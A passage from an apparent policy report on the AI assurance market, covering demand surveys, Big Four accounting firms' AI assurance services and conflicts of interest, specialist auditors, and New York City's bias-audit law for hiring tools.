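| Model cards (short documents describing a model) | 37% |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) | 35% |

The techniques at the top are ordinary business practices. Someone who has assessed the risk of a warehouse fire can truthfully say they are familiar with risk assessment, even if they have never assessed an AI system.

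DSIT attributes the 44% to "survey respondents", but Houghton and King's wording suggests that the question went only to leaders who already used AI. Their summary does not give the size of that group, the sampling method, any weighting or the survey dates, so readers cannot work out a margin of error. The summary appeared in June 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. The survey measured confidence and knowledge, not purchases. A manager who doesn't understand the rules may need a lawyer more than an auditor, and a manager may feel confident because the company has already paid for an audit.

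Some demand for AI assurance may be hidden because buyers use other terms for it. Only 10% of respondents preferred the term "AI assurance", which one banker called "too woolly", while 30% preferred "AI governance". A bank that has its models tested as part of risk management may regularly buy assurance without thinking of it as assurance.

Later surveys come from companies that sell certification or assurance. The British Standards Institution polled more than 850 business leaders in eight countries for *Trust in AI* (2025) and reports that only 30% had a formal process for assessing where AI might introduce new vulnerabilities. Compared with the 98% in the UK survey, this suggests that many companies know what a risk assessment is but have not done one for AI, although the two samples differ. EY (2025) found that nearly 98% of its 100 UK respondents had lost money through unmanaged AI risks,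 with an average loss of $3.9 million. This figure deserves little weight, because demand for assurance would probably be much higher if losses on that scale were almost universal.

### Why companies buy less than they should

The four barriers that Frontier Economics identified would keep demand low even among companies that understand the risks.

Buyers cannot judge the quality of an audit. Suppose one firm offers a thorough audit for £60,000 and another offers a superficial one for £15,000, and both produce similar-looking reports. Buyers will tend to choose the cheaper audit, which makes it hard for the better firm to survive. Professional qualifications could help buyers choose, but in September 2025 the UK government found that none of the existing certifications of competence in AI assurance were issued by a UKAS-accredited organisation.

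The benefits of an audit often go to people other than the buyer. Suppose that auditing a recruitment tool costs £40,000 and would prevent £150,000 of expected harm, £120,000 of it to wrongly rejected applicants and £30,000 to the employer. The audit is worth doing overall, but the employer would lose £10,000 by buying it. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) treats the failure to price such external costs as part of a wider market failure. Liability can shift these costs to the employer, but only if the applicants can find out what happened and win compensation.

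Uncertainty about the rules makes it sensible to wait. Companies that waited benefited when the EU postponed its rules. A provider that had prepared a recruitment tool for the original August 2026 deadline had finished 16 months early, and may have to repeat some of the work once the standards are ready. In the UK survey, 43% of firms felt they had a limited understanding of both the UK's regulatory approach and other countries' approaches.

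Finally, vendors do not buy audits because few customers ask for them, and customers do not ask because few vendors have been audited. Insurers face the same problem. They need data from many tested systems to price the risk well, but companies have little reason to pay for testing until it affects their premiums.

Some companies also have reasons not to buy assurance that do not depend on any market failure. Wahl notes that developers worry about exposing their models and documents to outsiders, and that they often have capable testing teams of their own. An external audit gives a company with such a team more credibility with others but may teach it little.

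### The case of defence and security

Karner and colleagues held 15 interviews with government and industry participants in 2025 and found that defence and security organisations had a strong need for AI assurance but an uneven interest in buying it from outsiders. These organisations are used to testing equipment, and their mistakes can kill people or cause miscarriages of justice, so ignorance of the risks is probably not the main obstacle to buying.

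The intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when there was hardly an external market, so they built their own teams. They now have little reason to switch. Vetting a new supplier takes time, and one interviewee described existing internal processes as "free resources". Secrecy also limits the choice of supplier, because an agency often cannot describe its needs to a company that lacks security clearance. For this reason, some police organisations keep using the same few vetted companies, and interviewees worried about becoming dependent on them.

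The armed forces have more reason to buy assurance. They are short of AI specialists, and several interviewees called outside providers "critical". Interviewees also wanted independent tests because they did not trust vendors to test their own systems. JSP 936, an internal Ministry of Defence policy on dependable AI, has helped to start conversations about assurance. Funding is a harder problem, because much of the UK's money for autonomous systems will not arrive until 2027. One interviewee warned that buying models the way the ministry buys tanks would produce "one model a decade". Some buyers assume that any system they buy has already been assured.

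Interviewees said that suppliers do not always offer what these customers need, because some assurance companies concentrate on frontier AI while the customers use many other kinds of system. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common any of these problems is, and the findings may not apply to other sectors, few of which work under such secrecy.

### Whether procurement and insurance can replace a legal mandate

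At the Glasgow workshop, Pratt asked which policies would do most to raise demand for assurance. Of 76 respondents, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency through registers of AI uses and reports of incidents, a difference of about four people. Insurance and legal protection for assured systems were less popular. The attendees included sellers of assurance.

Advocates of insurance have a good historical precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which American property insurers set up in 1894 to test electrical equipment because they were paying for the fires it caused. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the laboratory earned its authority while it answered to those insurers. Its mark became a practical test of whether insurers would cover a product, although the law did not require manufacturers to obtain it.

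The same history also supports mandates. Trout and colleagues describe how electrical codes later required certain building materials and sprinklers to be certified by an approved body such as Underwriters Laboratories. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of car insurers, who funded crash-safety ratings and lobbied for laws requiring airbags. In both cases private companies developed the tests, and legislators then extended them to manufacturers that might otherwise have ignored them.

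Trout and colleagues warn that if a mandate comes before the tests are ready, legislators may lock in a standard that has little to do with risk or that companies can easily game. The EU had a milder version of this problem when it set a date for its duties and then had to postpone it, partly because the standards were late. But voluntary schemes also need agreed standards. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thinks using market incentives instead of regulation would require organisations to create shared definitions and practices.

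Procurement should work reasonably well where the buyer would suffer from a failure, as a bank would if an agent sent payments to the wrong accounts. It works badly for a rejected job applicant, who has no say in which tool the employer buys. Insurance helps that applicant only if the law makes somebody liable. A legal duty to commission an independent audit seems necessary where victims cannot easily discover or prove the harm, but the EU AI Act does not impose one for recruitment tools.

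Insurance is weakest against a fault in a model that thousands of companies share. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could lead to claims on many policies at once. Leung and colleagues found no public insurance product that covers these accumulated losses. Trout and colleagues suggest arrangements for the most severe risks from frontier models, such as a mutual insurer owned by the developers and financial backing from governments.

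## The Big Four accounting firms

In June 2025 Deloitte, EY and PwC told the Financial Times that they were preparing to sell assurance over AI systems, hoping that their reputations as financial auditors would win them the work (Kissin, 2025, *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*). PwC launched its US service the next day, KPMG followed in September, and Deloitte expanded its own range in August 2026. The firms have published much more about the services they offer than about the work they have completed.

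Much of what the Big Four publish about AI also concerns their own use of it when they audit clients' accounts. This is not AI assurance, because the accountant's opinion is still about the accounts. *EY leverages AI for audit* (Cohn, 2026), for example, describes how EY uses AI to make these audits more thorough. Job titles add to the confusion, as EY's global AI assurance leader wrote *How auditors harness responsible AI to identify trends and sharpen focus* (Jackson, 2025), which is about financial audits. *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the guidance issued in October 2026 by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US profession's main body, is also about financial audits. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit software company Caseware avoids the term "AI audit" because of this confusion and prefers "assurance over AI", according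 to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*.

### How an engagement works

Outside the United States, accountants can use ISAE 3000 (Revised), an international standard from 2013 for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote it in general terms, and accountants already apply it to sustainability reports and internal controls. EY's *AI assessments*, a policy paper written with two accountancy bodies, proposes using it for AI as well.

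American accountants follow the AICPA's attestation standards. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes their three layers: a section that applies to every engagement, a 200 series with rules for each level of service, and a 300 series with additional rules for particular subjects. The 300 series has no section on AI, so an accountant who examines an AI system follows only the first two layers.

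Suppose a software company sells banks an AI agent that answers customers' complaints and can offer refunds of up to £100. The company asks one of the Big Four for a report the banks can read.

The firm can accept the job only if it has people who understand both AI and assurance, the client is willing to open its records, and the firm is independent of what it will assess. If the firm's consultants designed the agent's refund limit, its assurance team would be checking its colleagues' work, and the firm might have to decline.

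The accountant and the company agree on the criteria for judging the agent. EY's paper says these should be relevant, objective, measurable, complete and visible to the report's readers. "The agent treats customers fairly" fails this test because two competent accountants could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. "An employee approves every refund above £100" and "the company tests each new version on 500 past complaints before release" both pass.

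The report has to state which version of the agent it covers, which controls, and for what period. EY distinguishes between AI assessments of governance, conformity with rules, and performance. A governance report could confirm that the company tests each version without revealing how often the agent gives customers wrong answers. If the company rents the underlying model from a frontier developer, the report would probably exclude that developer's work, as SOC reports often exclude the work of suppliers.

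The accountant gathers evidence by interviewing staff, inspecting records and repeating some of the company's checks. If the company released 240 updates in a year, the accountant might sample 25 of them and look for the test results. Even if all 25 were in order, the accountant could not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, that the company had skipped the tests for as many as 25 of the 240. Testing the agent's answers is harder still, because the same complaint can produce different replies on different days. EY warns that changes in a model's results over time can make an assessment outdated and misleading.

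The amount of evidence the accountant gathers depends on the level of assurance the company chooses. Reasonable assurance, which the American standards call an examination, requires enough work to support a positive opinion that the company met the criteria in all material respects. Limited assurance, or a review, requires less work, mostly enquiries and analysis. The accountant concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company had failed to meet the criteria. In a third type of American engagement, the client and the accountant agree on specific procedures, and the accountant reports the findings without a conclusion.

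In the report, the accountant sets out the criteria, the work done, its limits and the conclusion. If 3 of the 25 sampled updates had no test results, the accountant would have to consider a qualified opinion, which would show the banks where the company fell short. A clean report would give the banks assurance that the refund limit and the testing process worked during the period, but not that the agent resolves complaints well.

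The same procedure can use ISO/IEC 42001 as its criteria. EY gives the worked example of an accountant assessing a company's AI management system against the standard. The accountant then issues an assurance report rather than a certificate.

### When nobody agrees on the criteria

Accountants have used this procedure for many subjects, and most of it carries over easily to AI, except for the choice of criteria. In *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), the consultant Tim Gordon asked "What are we actually assuring for or against?" He thought more assurers were probably still working out what to do than were doing it. Four months later, in CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), someone who co-wrote a joint paper by the AICPA and CPA Canada similarly said that many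 firms in North America were "still exploring" the service.

AI is difficult to assure partly because no single error threshold suits every use. In a Journal of Accountancy article, Richard Jackson of EY compares an AI that books a holiday with one that performs heart surgery. A 1% error rate would be a nuisance in the first and intolerable in the second, so a general standard can hardly set the threshold. EY also finds terms such as "fairness" and "transparency" too ambiguous to assess without further definition.

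An accountant can respond by using an existing framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST AI RMF. Both are public and widely known, but they mostly concern how a company governs its AI. Jackson acknowledges that a firm that wants to report on what a system does has to supplement them.

Alternatively, the vendor and the accountant can write criteria for the job. Supkis Cheek calls this "scope negotiation" and says it begins with the vendor considering its own risks. This is sensible because the vendor knows the product best, but it also lets the vendor leave out whatever it expects to fail. The standards limit this by requiring criteria that are complete and visible to readers, but a bank's procurement officer may not notice what is missing. Two vendors could both hold clean reports from the same firm after passing quite different examinations.

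In October 2026 the AICPA proposed a partial remedy, draft changes to the SOC 2 criteria that add points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, the poisoning of training data and risks from automated decisions, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). The public can comment until 15 January 2027. If approved, the criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although firms could adopt them earlier. Points of focus illustrate how a company might satisfy a criterion, so the change would give accountants a common list of AI risks but would not set acceptable error rates. The AICPA has also joined AIUC in a separate certification offering, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

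### What each firm sells

All four firms sell advice, tests and formal assurance, often under one brand name.

| Firm | Advice and readiness | Testing | Formal assurance | Standards and frameworks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | Governance advice, preparation for assurance | Accuracy, fairness, explainability, robustness | Reports on AI controls; ISO/IEC 42001 certification in Canada | IAASB and AICPA standards, ISO/IEC 42001 |
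| KPMG | Risk assessments, governance principles for boards | Model validation, statistical tests | Attestation | SOC, FedRAMP, SWIFT, HITRUST |
| Deloitte | Governance design, readiness assessments, AI strategy | Model validation | SOC reports and certifications | SOC, its own Trustworthy AI framework |
| EY | Regulatory readiness, governance design, advice to boards | Fairness, explainability, privacy | SOC reports and other attestations | ISAE 3000, ISO/IEC 42001, NIST AI RMF, SOC |

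#### PwC

PwC (2025) launched "Assurance for AI" in the United States on 3 June 2025, which it described as a "first-to-market" service. PwC Canada (2025) followed two weeks later, and PwC Australia has launched a service under the same name. PwC CEE (2025), the network's arm in Central and Eastern Europe, used the same description in November.

In July, PwC UK (2025) began offering formal, independent assurance over clients' AI controls, under professional standards such as those of the IAASB. It distinguished between its products more clearly than the other Big Four firms did, describing this assurance as "distinct from" the advice and testing it had sold for years. A PwC test of whether a chatbot answers accurately therefore counts as advisory work, and a client that bought only the test would have no independent opinion to show its customers.

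PwC's US firm prepares its formal product, the AI Risk Report, under AICPA standards, according to PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems*. It expects to sell the report to companies that offer AI products to other businesses, to technology and risk executives, and to boards facing questions from regulators. PwC presents the service as a path from readiness work to independent assurance, so the same client may well buy both.

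In February 2026 PwC Canada began offering certification against ISO/IEC 42001. Consulting.ca's *PwC Canada launches new AI governance certification solution* (2026) reports PwC's claim to be the first Big Four firm to do so, while CanadianSME's *PwC Canada launches groundbreaking AI governance certification to build Trust in AI* limits the claim to North America. Both articles call the product "accreditation services", although PwC is selling certification.

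PwC has also disclosed one piece of completed work. According to PwC UK, the firm independently tested a generative AI product in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. The pilot aimed to work out good practice for technical testing, so PwC's role in it is evidence that the firm can test such a product, but little evidence of how many clients pay for an assurance report.

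#### KPMG

KPMG US announced four AI assurance services on 25 September 2025 (Bramwell, 2025, *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*). The first assesses the risks of AI models and tests the controls around them. The second validates models for accuracy and compliance. The third, which is the closest to a financial audit, reviews AI-related changes to systems that affect a client's financial reporting. The fourth provides formal attestation against "defined standards or frameworks".

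KPMG named four frameworks for attestation: SOC, the US government's FedRAMP scheme for cloud services, the security rules of the SWIFT payments network, and HITRUST, a security scheme that started in health care. All four predate the wide use of generative AI and mainly concern security or financial controls. Attestation against them can reassure buyers that an AI service protects their data, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of the AI's decisions. KPMG examines those decisions more directly in its model validation.

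KPMG has since begun to prepare clients for the new SOC 2 criteria with a webcast on when AI becomes relevant to a SOC examination. It also advises boards, and in Fortune (2026) it promoted AI governance principles it wrote with the business school INSEAD, describing them as a "survival guide".

#### Deloitte

Deloitte (2026) announced an expanded "AI Controls and Assurance" range on 12 August 2026, covering an unusually wide mix of work. Deloitte offers to write a client's AI strategy, design its governance, redesign its controls, validate its models and assess whether the client is ready to meet a standard. It also works with large cloud companies to build controls into their AI products, and offers third-party reports such as SOC reports.

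Deloitte says it develops these services in line with its own Trustworthy AI framework. That is reasonable for advice, since a consultant needs a method. If an assessor used its own framework as the criteria for an independent opinion, its results would be hard to compare with those of other firms. Deloitte does not say it uses the framework this way, and its SOC reports use the AICPA's criteria.

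#### EY

EY was the most cautious of the firms in the summer of 2025. Its UK technology risk leader, Pragasen Morgan, told the Financial Times that EY was "still quite a way away" from giving unequivocal assurance of an AI model, and thought the other three were too. Morgan cited the large potential liabilities if an assured product failed, and models whose behaviour changes over time.

EY has instead extended its existing services. Jackson told Journal of Accountancy that it was updating its SOC reports and developing attestations for the stages of an AI system's life, from development to retirement. For British public bodies, EY (2026) lists rapid assessments, reviews of readiness for new regulation, fairness and privacy tests, and a product called the Confidence Index. Most of these services are advice or testing. EY's global head of assurance told Accounting Today (*The three ways to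 assess AI*) that clients wanted trust services that fitted EY's existing work on assessments, readiness and compliance.

EY's guidance for directors covers both the risks of AI and the profits from it. EY's *An assessment of AI oversight effectiveness* is a questionnaire for board members to review how well they oversee AI. Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, urge more active oversight. By contrast, *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), which carries EY's advice, recommends judging each manager partly on how much value they get from AI, within the risks the board has accepted.

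#### What the firms have disclosed

PwC and Deloitte launched these services without naming clients or giving prices, staff numbers or revenue. Bramwell's account of KPMG's launch has no such figures either, and EY's policy paper discusses assessments in general, without data on its own sales. The firms publish the size of their whole networks, but Deloitte's total of about 470,000 people, for example, includes its tax advisers and auditors.

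Confidentiality partly explains the lack of public reports. Accountants usually restrict a SOC 2 report to the client and its customers, and a detailed report on AI controls would help an attacker. The lack of public reports is therefore poor evidence that the firms have no work. But a firm could usefully publish the number of reports it has signed without identifying anyone. DSIT's figures for early 2024 are a poor guide to the accounting firms' share of the market, and the Big Four have published nothing since then that would give a better estimate.

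### The comparison with sustainability reports

The firms have in mind the boom in checking companies' environmental, social and governance figures, which gave auditors a new source of income. Kissin compares AI assurance with that boom. In the United States, 73% of the S&P 500 companies that reported on sustainability in 2023 had outside assurance over at least part of the information, according to an industry analysis that Journal of Accountancy cites. That share is high for mostly voluntary work, but it includes companies that used assurers other than accountants or had only a few numbers checked, so it does not show how much the Big Four earned.

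Sustainability assurance has some advantages over AI assurance. A company's report on its carbon emissions gives a figure in tonnes, and the accountant can check the calculation against established methods. Companies publish such reports every year, mainly for investors. AI has no equivalent. A company may have hundreds of AI systems and no public statement about how well they work, and the accountant would first have to help decide what to measure.

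Standards for sustainability assurance are also further along than those for AI. The IAASB issued a standard specifically for sustainability assurance in November 2024, and the AICPA has proposed two matching American sections that would take effect in June 2029, as RSM's *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards* explains. The nearest equivalent for AI is the set of optional points in the SOC 2 draft.

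The biggest difference between sustainability assurance and AI assurance may be legal. The EU requires its largest companies to obtain limited assurance on their sustainability reports, which guarantees assurers some business, whereas the EU AI Act mostly lets providers of stand-alone systems assess themselves. The growth of sustainability assurance supports the idea that accountants can build a large business outside finance. It gives much less reason to expect AI assurance to grow as fast, at least until customers or governments start to ask for reports in a standard form.

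### Advising on AI and assessing it

The Big Four advise companies on adopting AI, help technology companies sell it and offer to judge whether it works. Critics have long objected to a similar conflict of interest in accounting firms that both audit and advise. The conflict is harder to see with AI because the firms often sell advice and assurance together. Deloitte describes its range as "combining advisory and assurance services". When KPMG launched its AI assurance services, its head of advisory said that deploying AI and making it trustworthy "aren't separate initiatives". KPMG delivers some of the work through technology from Microsoft and ServiceNow.

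The conflict of interest is clearest when a firm sells both consulting and assurance to the same client. For example, if a bank paid a firm £2 million to design the governance of its AI agents and then asked the same firm for a £150,000 assurance report, a critical report would embarrass the firm's consultants and might lose the firm the larger contract. Even an honest accountant could overlook a flaw, having probably learned the same methods as the consultants.

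The code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) requires a firm to be independent when it performs an assurance engagement. The firm must identify anything that threatens its independence, such as reviewing its own work or depending on the client's fees. It must then remove the threat, reduce it to an acceptable level or turn the job down. A firm may not make management decisions about the subject it is assessing. In the United States, the AICPA's code also requires independence for attestation.

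American securities law is stricter about the auditor of a listed company's accounts. It generally bars that auditor from designing the client's financial information systems, running its internal audit or acting as its management, so Deloitte could not normally sell a listed audit client the redesign of controls over financial reporting that it advertises. These restrictions apply only to the firm that audits the accounts. If another firm audits the bank in the example, Deloitte could both advise the bank on its AI and give an opinion on that AI, subject only to the codes' more flexible tests.

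The firms answer that they keep the services apart. PwC UK says its formal assurance is distinct from its advisory work, and EY's paper lists freedom from conflicts of interest among the qualities of a credible assessor. Journal of Accountancy, which the AICPA publishes, adds that American accountants need a licence and can face scrutiny if they break the rules on objectivity. These safeguards matter because an accountant who signs a false opinion can lose the right to practise, while many other sellers of AI assurance answer to no professional body.

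But the rules apply only to formal assurance engagements, and much of what the firms sell is other work. A vendor could truthfully tell its customers that a Big Four firm had tested its chatbot even if the work was advisory, meaning that the firm gave no opinion and did not have to be independent of the vendor. Customers should therefore ask for the report and check which professional standard it cites.

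The codes also deal with threats from particular clients and relationships, but barely cover a firm's general interest in a growing market for AI. PwC UK's audit technology chief said that companies hesitate about "pressing go" on new AI products and that independent assurance can give them the confidence to proceed. That fairly describes the benefit if the product is good, but it also means that the customer is hoping for a favourable assessment. The assessed company also pays for the assessment, which adds to the pressure to give one, and other assessors have the same problem.

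Liability gives the firms an opposing incentive. Morgan's caution suggests that EY worried more about vouching for a product that later failed than about losing a sale. If that is typical, the most likely result is that a firm gives an accurate opinion on a narrow question, such as whether the company followed its own approval process, and readers take it as a verdict on the AI. In its paper, EY asks policymakers to address such "expectation gaps". The firms could do some of this themselves by stating on the first page of each report what they did not test.

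### Errors in the firms' own reports

Deloitte has twice had to correct reports to governments that contained false references linked to its use of AI. In Australia, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid it about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report, published in mid-2025, cited academic works that did not exist. It also included an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment. Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong, and the department said in October 2025 that the firm would repay the last instalment of its fee. Unlike the original, the corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model.

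The department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed, and Deloitte said it had resolved the matter with the client. The fee was about $290,000, apparently the sum in the title of Germer (2026), *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*. This opinion piece uses failures at large firms to question the role of AI in auditing.

A similar problem emerged in Canada a month later, when journalists found citations to nonexistent research papers in a health workforce plan. The province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for the plan. Deloitte Canada said it stood by its recommendations and would correct the citations. It said it had used AI only to support a small number of references, not to write the report.

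Both documents were consulting reports, and neither contained an accountant's assurance opinion. Attestation work follows different standards and gets more review than consulting work. The two reports are also a tiny share of what Deloitte produces, and they are not evidence about EY, KPMG or PwC. They are not enough to support Germer's broader conclusion, at least as worded in the title.

The errors still matter to anyone considering Deloitte as an assessor of AI. Checking whether a cited paper exists takes a few minutes, and the firm's reviewers either did not check or did not check thoroughly. By 2025, fabricated references were among the best-known faults of language models. Deloitte sells clients controls against this kind of failure, so a prospective client could reasonably ask what controls Deloitte has since applied to its own reports and whether anyone outside the firm has tested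 them.

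## Specialist audit and testing companies

Specialist companies sell four main kinds of AI assurance: bias audits, technical tests, governance audits and assessments tied to insurance. Bias audits are by far the best publicly documented, because a New York City law has required employers to publish them since July 2023. The law created a market for independent audits where almost none had existed, and researchers have since reviewed most of the resulting audits.

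### What the specialists deliver

Eticas, which has audited AI systems for years, now does much of its bias auditing with software. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who both work at Eticas, describes the version the company built for New York's law. The client supplies records of the people its hiring tool has assessed, and the software calculates the results the law requires for each group. A fuller version also measures bias in the data before and after the model processes them, and compares the client's hires with census figures for the city's population. Eticas says the New York version costs "a fraction" of a manual audit, but gives no price for either.

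Promptfoo, a start-up founded in 2024, makes software for technical tests. A bank developing a chatbot might use such a tool to send it thousands of hostile messages, including requests for another customer's balance. The bank would get a list of the messages that worked, fix the chatbot and run the test again. OpenAI says that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust Promptfoo, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier*.

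A governance audit covers a company's policies, responsibilities and records. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a "criterion audit", in which the auditor checks evidence against criteria fixed in advance, and applies it to the New York law. For a recruitment tool, a governance auditor might ask who approved it, who reads the complaints and whether anyone can switch it off. The company could pass on all three points even if the tool rejected far more women than men.

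An assessment tied to insurance ends in a decision on whether to cover a risk. According to Wahl, Armilla sells performance warranties to AI vendors as well as liability insurance. Wahl does not describe how Armilla assesses a system or what it charges. A warranty might promise that a tool for reading invoices will be right 97% of the time, and pay the customer if it is not. The insurer loses money if it judges the tool too generously, so it has a stronger incentive to be accurate than an auditor paid by the company it assesses. But the customer learns only that the insurer accepted the risk at some price, and an insurer can accept a poor product if the premium is high enough.

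DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), a study by UK regulators based on interviews with an unstated number of providers, found that larger providers worked across many sectors and were more likely to offer a full technical audit with recommendations tailored to the client. Smaller, less experienced providers often sold a more hands-off governance audit. This makes sense because reading policies takes fewer specialists than testing a model, but a buyer with a small budget may end up with little evidence about the system itself.

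Smaller providers had a reputation for being agile but lacking the staff to do high-quality work tailored to each client. Larger providers sometimes lacked expertise in narrow fields such as facial recognition and recruitment algorithms, which leaves room for small companies that specialise in one.

Many providers also struggled to get access to clients' systems, especially when another company had built them. Some place their own staff with the client or work through remote access. Others ask the client to include a right of access in its contract with the developer. If a client buys a system without such a clause, it may be unable to have anyone outside the developer test it properly.

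### How a New York bias audit works

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies people applying for a job or promotion and "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out the rules. The auditor must not work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the tool's vendor, and must not have helped to develop the tool. The department enforces the law but does not approve auditors. A vendor can commission an audit of its own product, but the employer remains responsible for making sure the audit has been done.

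Suppose a tool chooses applicants for interview. It assesses 400 men and selects 200, and it assesses 300 women and selects 126. The selection rates are 50% and 42%. The auditor then calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate:

women's impact ratio = 42% ÷ 50% = 0.84

The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in the example passes. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could publish the figure and keep using the tool, subject to other laws against discrimination.

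For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. This can be misleading if the employer interviews only the best candidates. If 500 men and 500 women are scored and 250 of each are above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and they are 80 men and 20 women, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's.

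Applicants who do not state their sex or race drop out of the calculations, although the employer has to publish their number. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, work out how much difference they could make. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

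Suppose another 100 applicants in the first example did not state their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, women's selection rate would be 126 ÷ 400, or 31.5%, and their impact ratio would be 0.63. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.13. These are extreme cases, but they show that the published ratio of 0.84 can be far from the true one when many answers are missing. The city does not let auditors guess people's sex or race when that information is missing.

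The employer publishes a summary of the audit, or a link to one, in the jobs section of its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rate and ratio for each group, and the date the employer began using the tool. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

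### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20% of the reports, and BABL AI produced 16%.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

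An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), examined 386 ratios in 13 reports and found nine (2.3%) below 0.8. The two findings are closer than they look, because this study counted ratios rather than audits. If 2.3% of ratios are low and the ratios are independent, a report with 30 of them has about a 50% chance of containing at least one low ratio.

Missing data on applicants' race or sex makes both sets of results hard to trust. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, this data was missing for some applicants, and in several audits those applicants far outnumbered the rest. Under the extreme assumption in the formula above, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8, compared with 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

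About 16% of the reports used test data, which the law allows when an employer has too few real records. The city has set no requirements for test data, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group on average, so a biased tool would probably get a good result from an audit based on them.

The law also lets employers pool their records. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington have posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to include results from the same analyses, all done by DCI. This may be legal, but someone applying to JetBlue cannot tell from such a report how JetBlue's own use of the tool affects applicants.

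Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. Under the law's definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. Wright and colleagues report that Holistic AI's audit for the property company Lendlease gave no impact ratios by race or ethnicity. One auditor graded tools as having "passed" various standards, including tools for which most applicants' data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on any standard.

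The law allows many of these weaknesses. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that it leaves the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino add that an employer can use data from any place and period, and they suspect from the population figures that some published audits used data from outside New York. They also object that the ratio measures one step in hiring and ignores the interviews that follow, and that auditors depend on clients to supply honest data. They suggest that regulators re-examine a small random share of audited systems in full, running each system to check that the data are genuine. Eticas sells more thorough audits and would gain from stricter rules, but researchers with no commercial interest found many of the same faults.

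### How many employers publish an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits from 391 employers. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. None of the reports explained the results well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

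The employers in that 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and the law largely lets employers decide whether they do. Suppose two companies buy the same software. One gives the software's score 60% of the weight in its decisions, and the other gives it 45% and an interview 55%. Only the first needs an audit, unless the second lets the score overrule its interviewers. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

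The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the law had been in force for only a few months. But the later search showed little improvement. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, although the law requires an audit every year.

Wright and colleagues report that several auditors said in interviews that they had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Lawyers may well recommend this, because the fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants bring a much larger discrimination claim. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas before the students began their search. The auditors also said that many of the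 tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

### Weak enforcement

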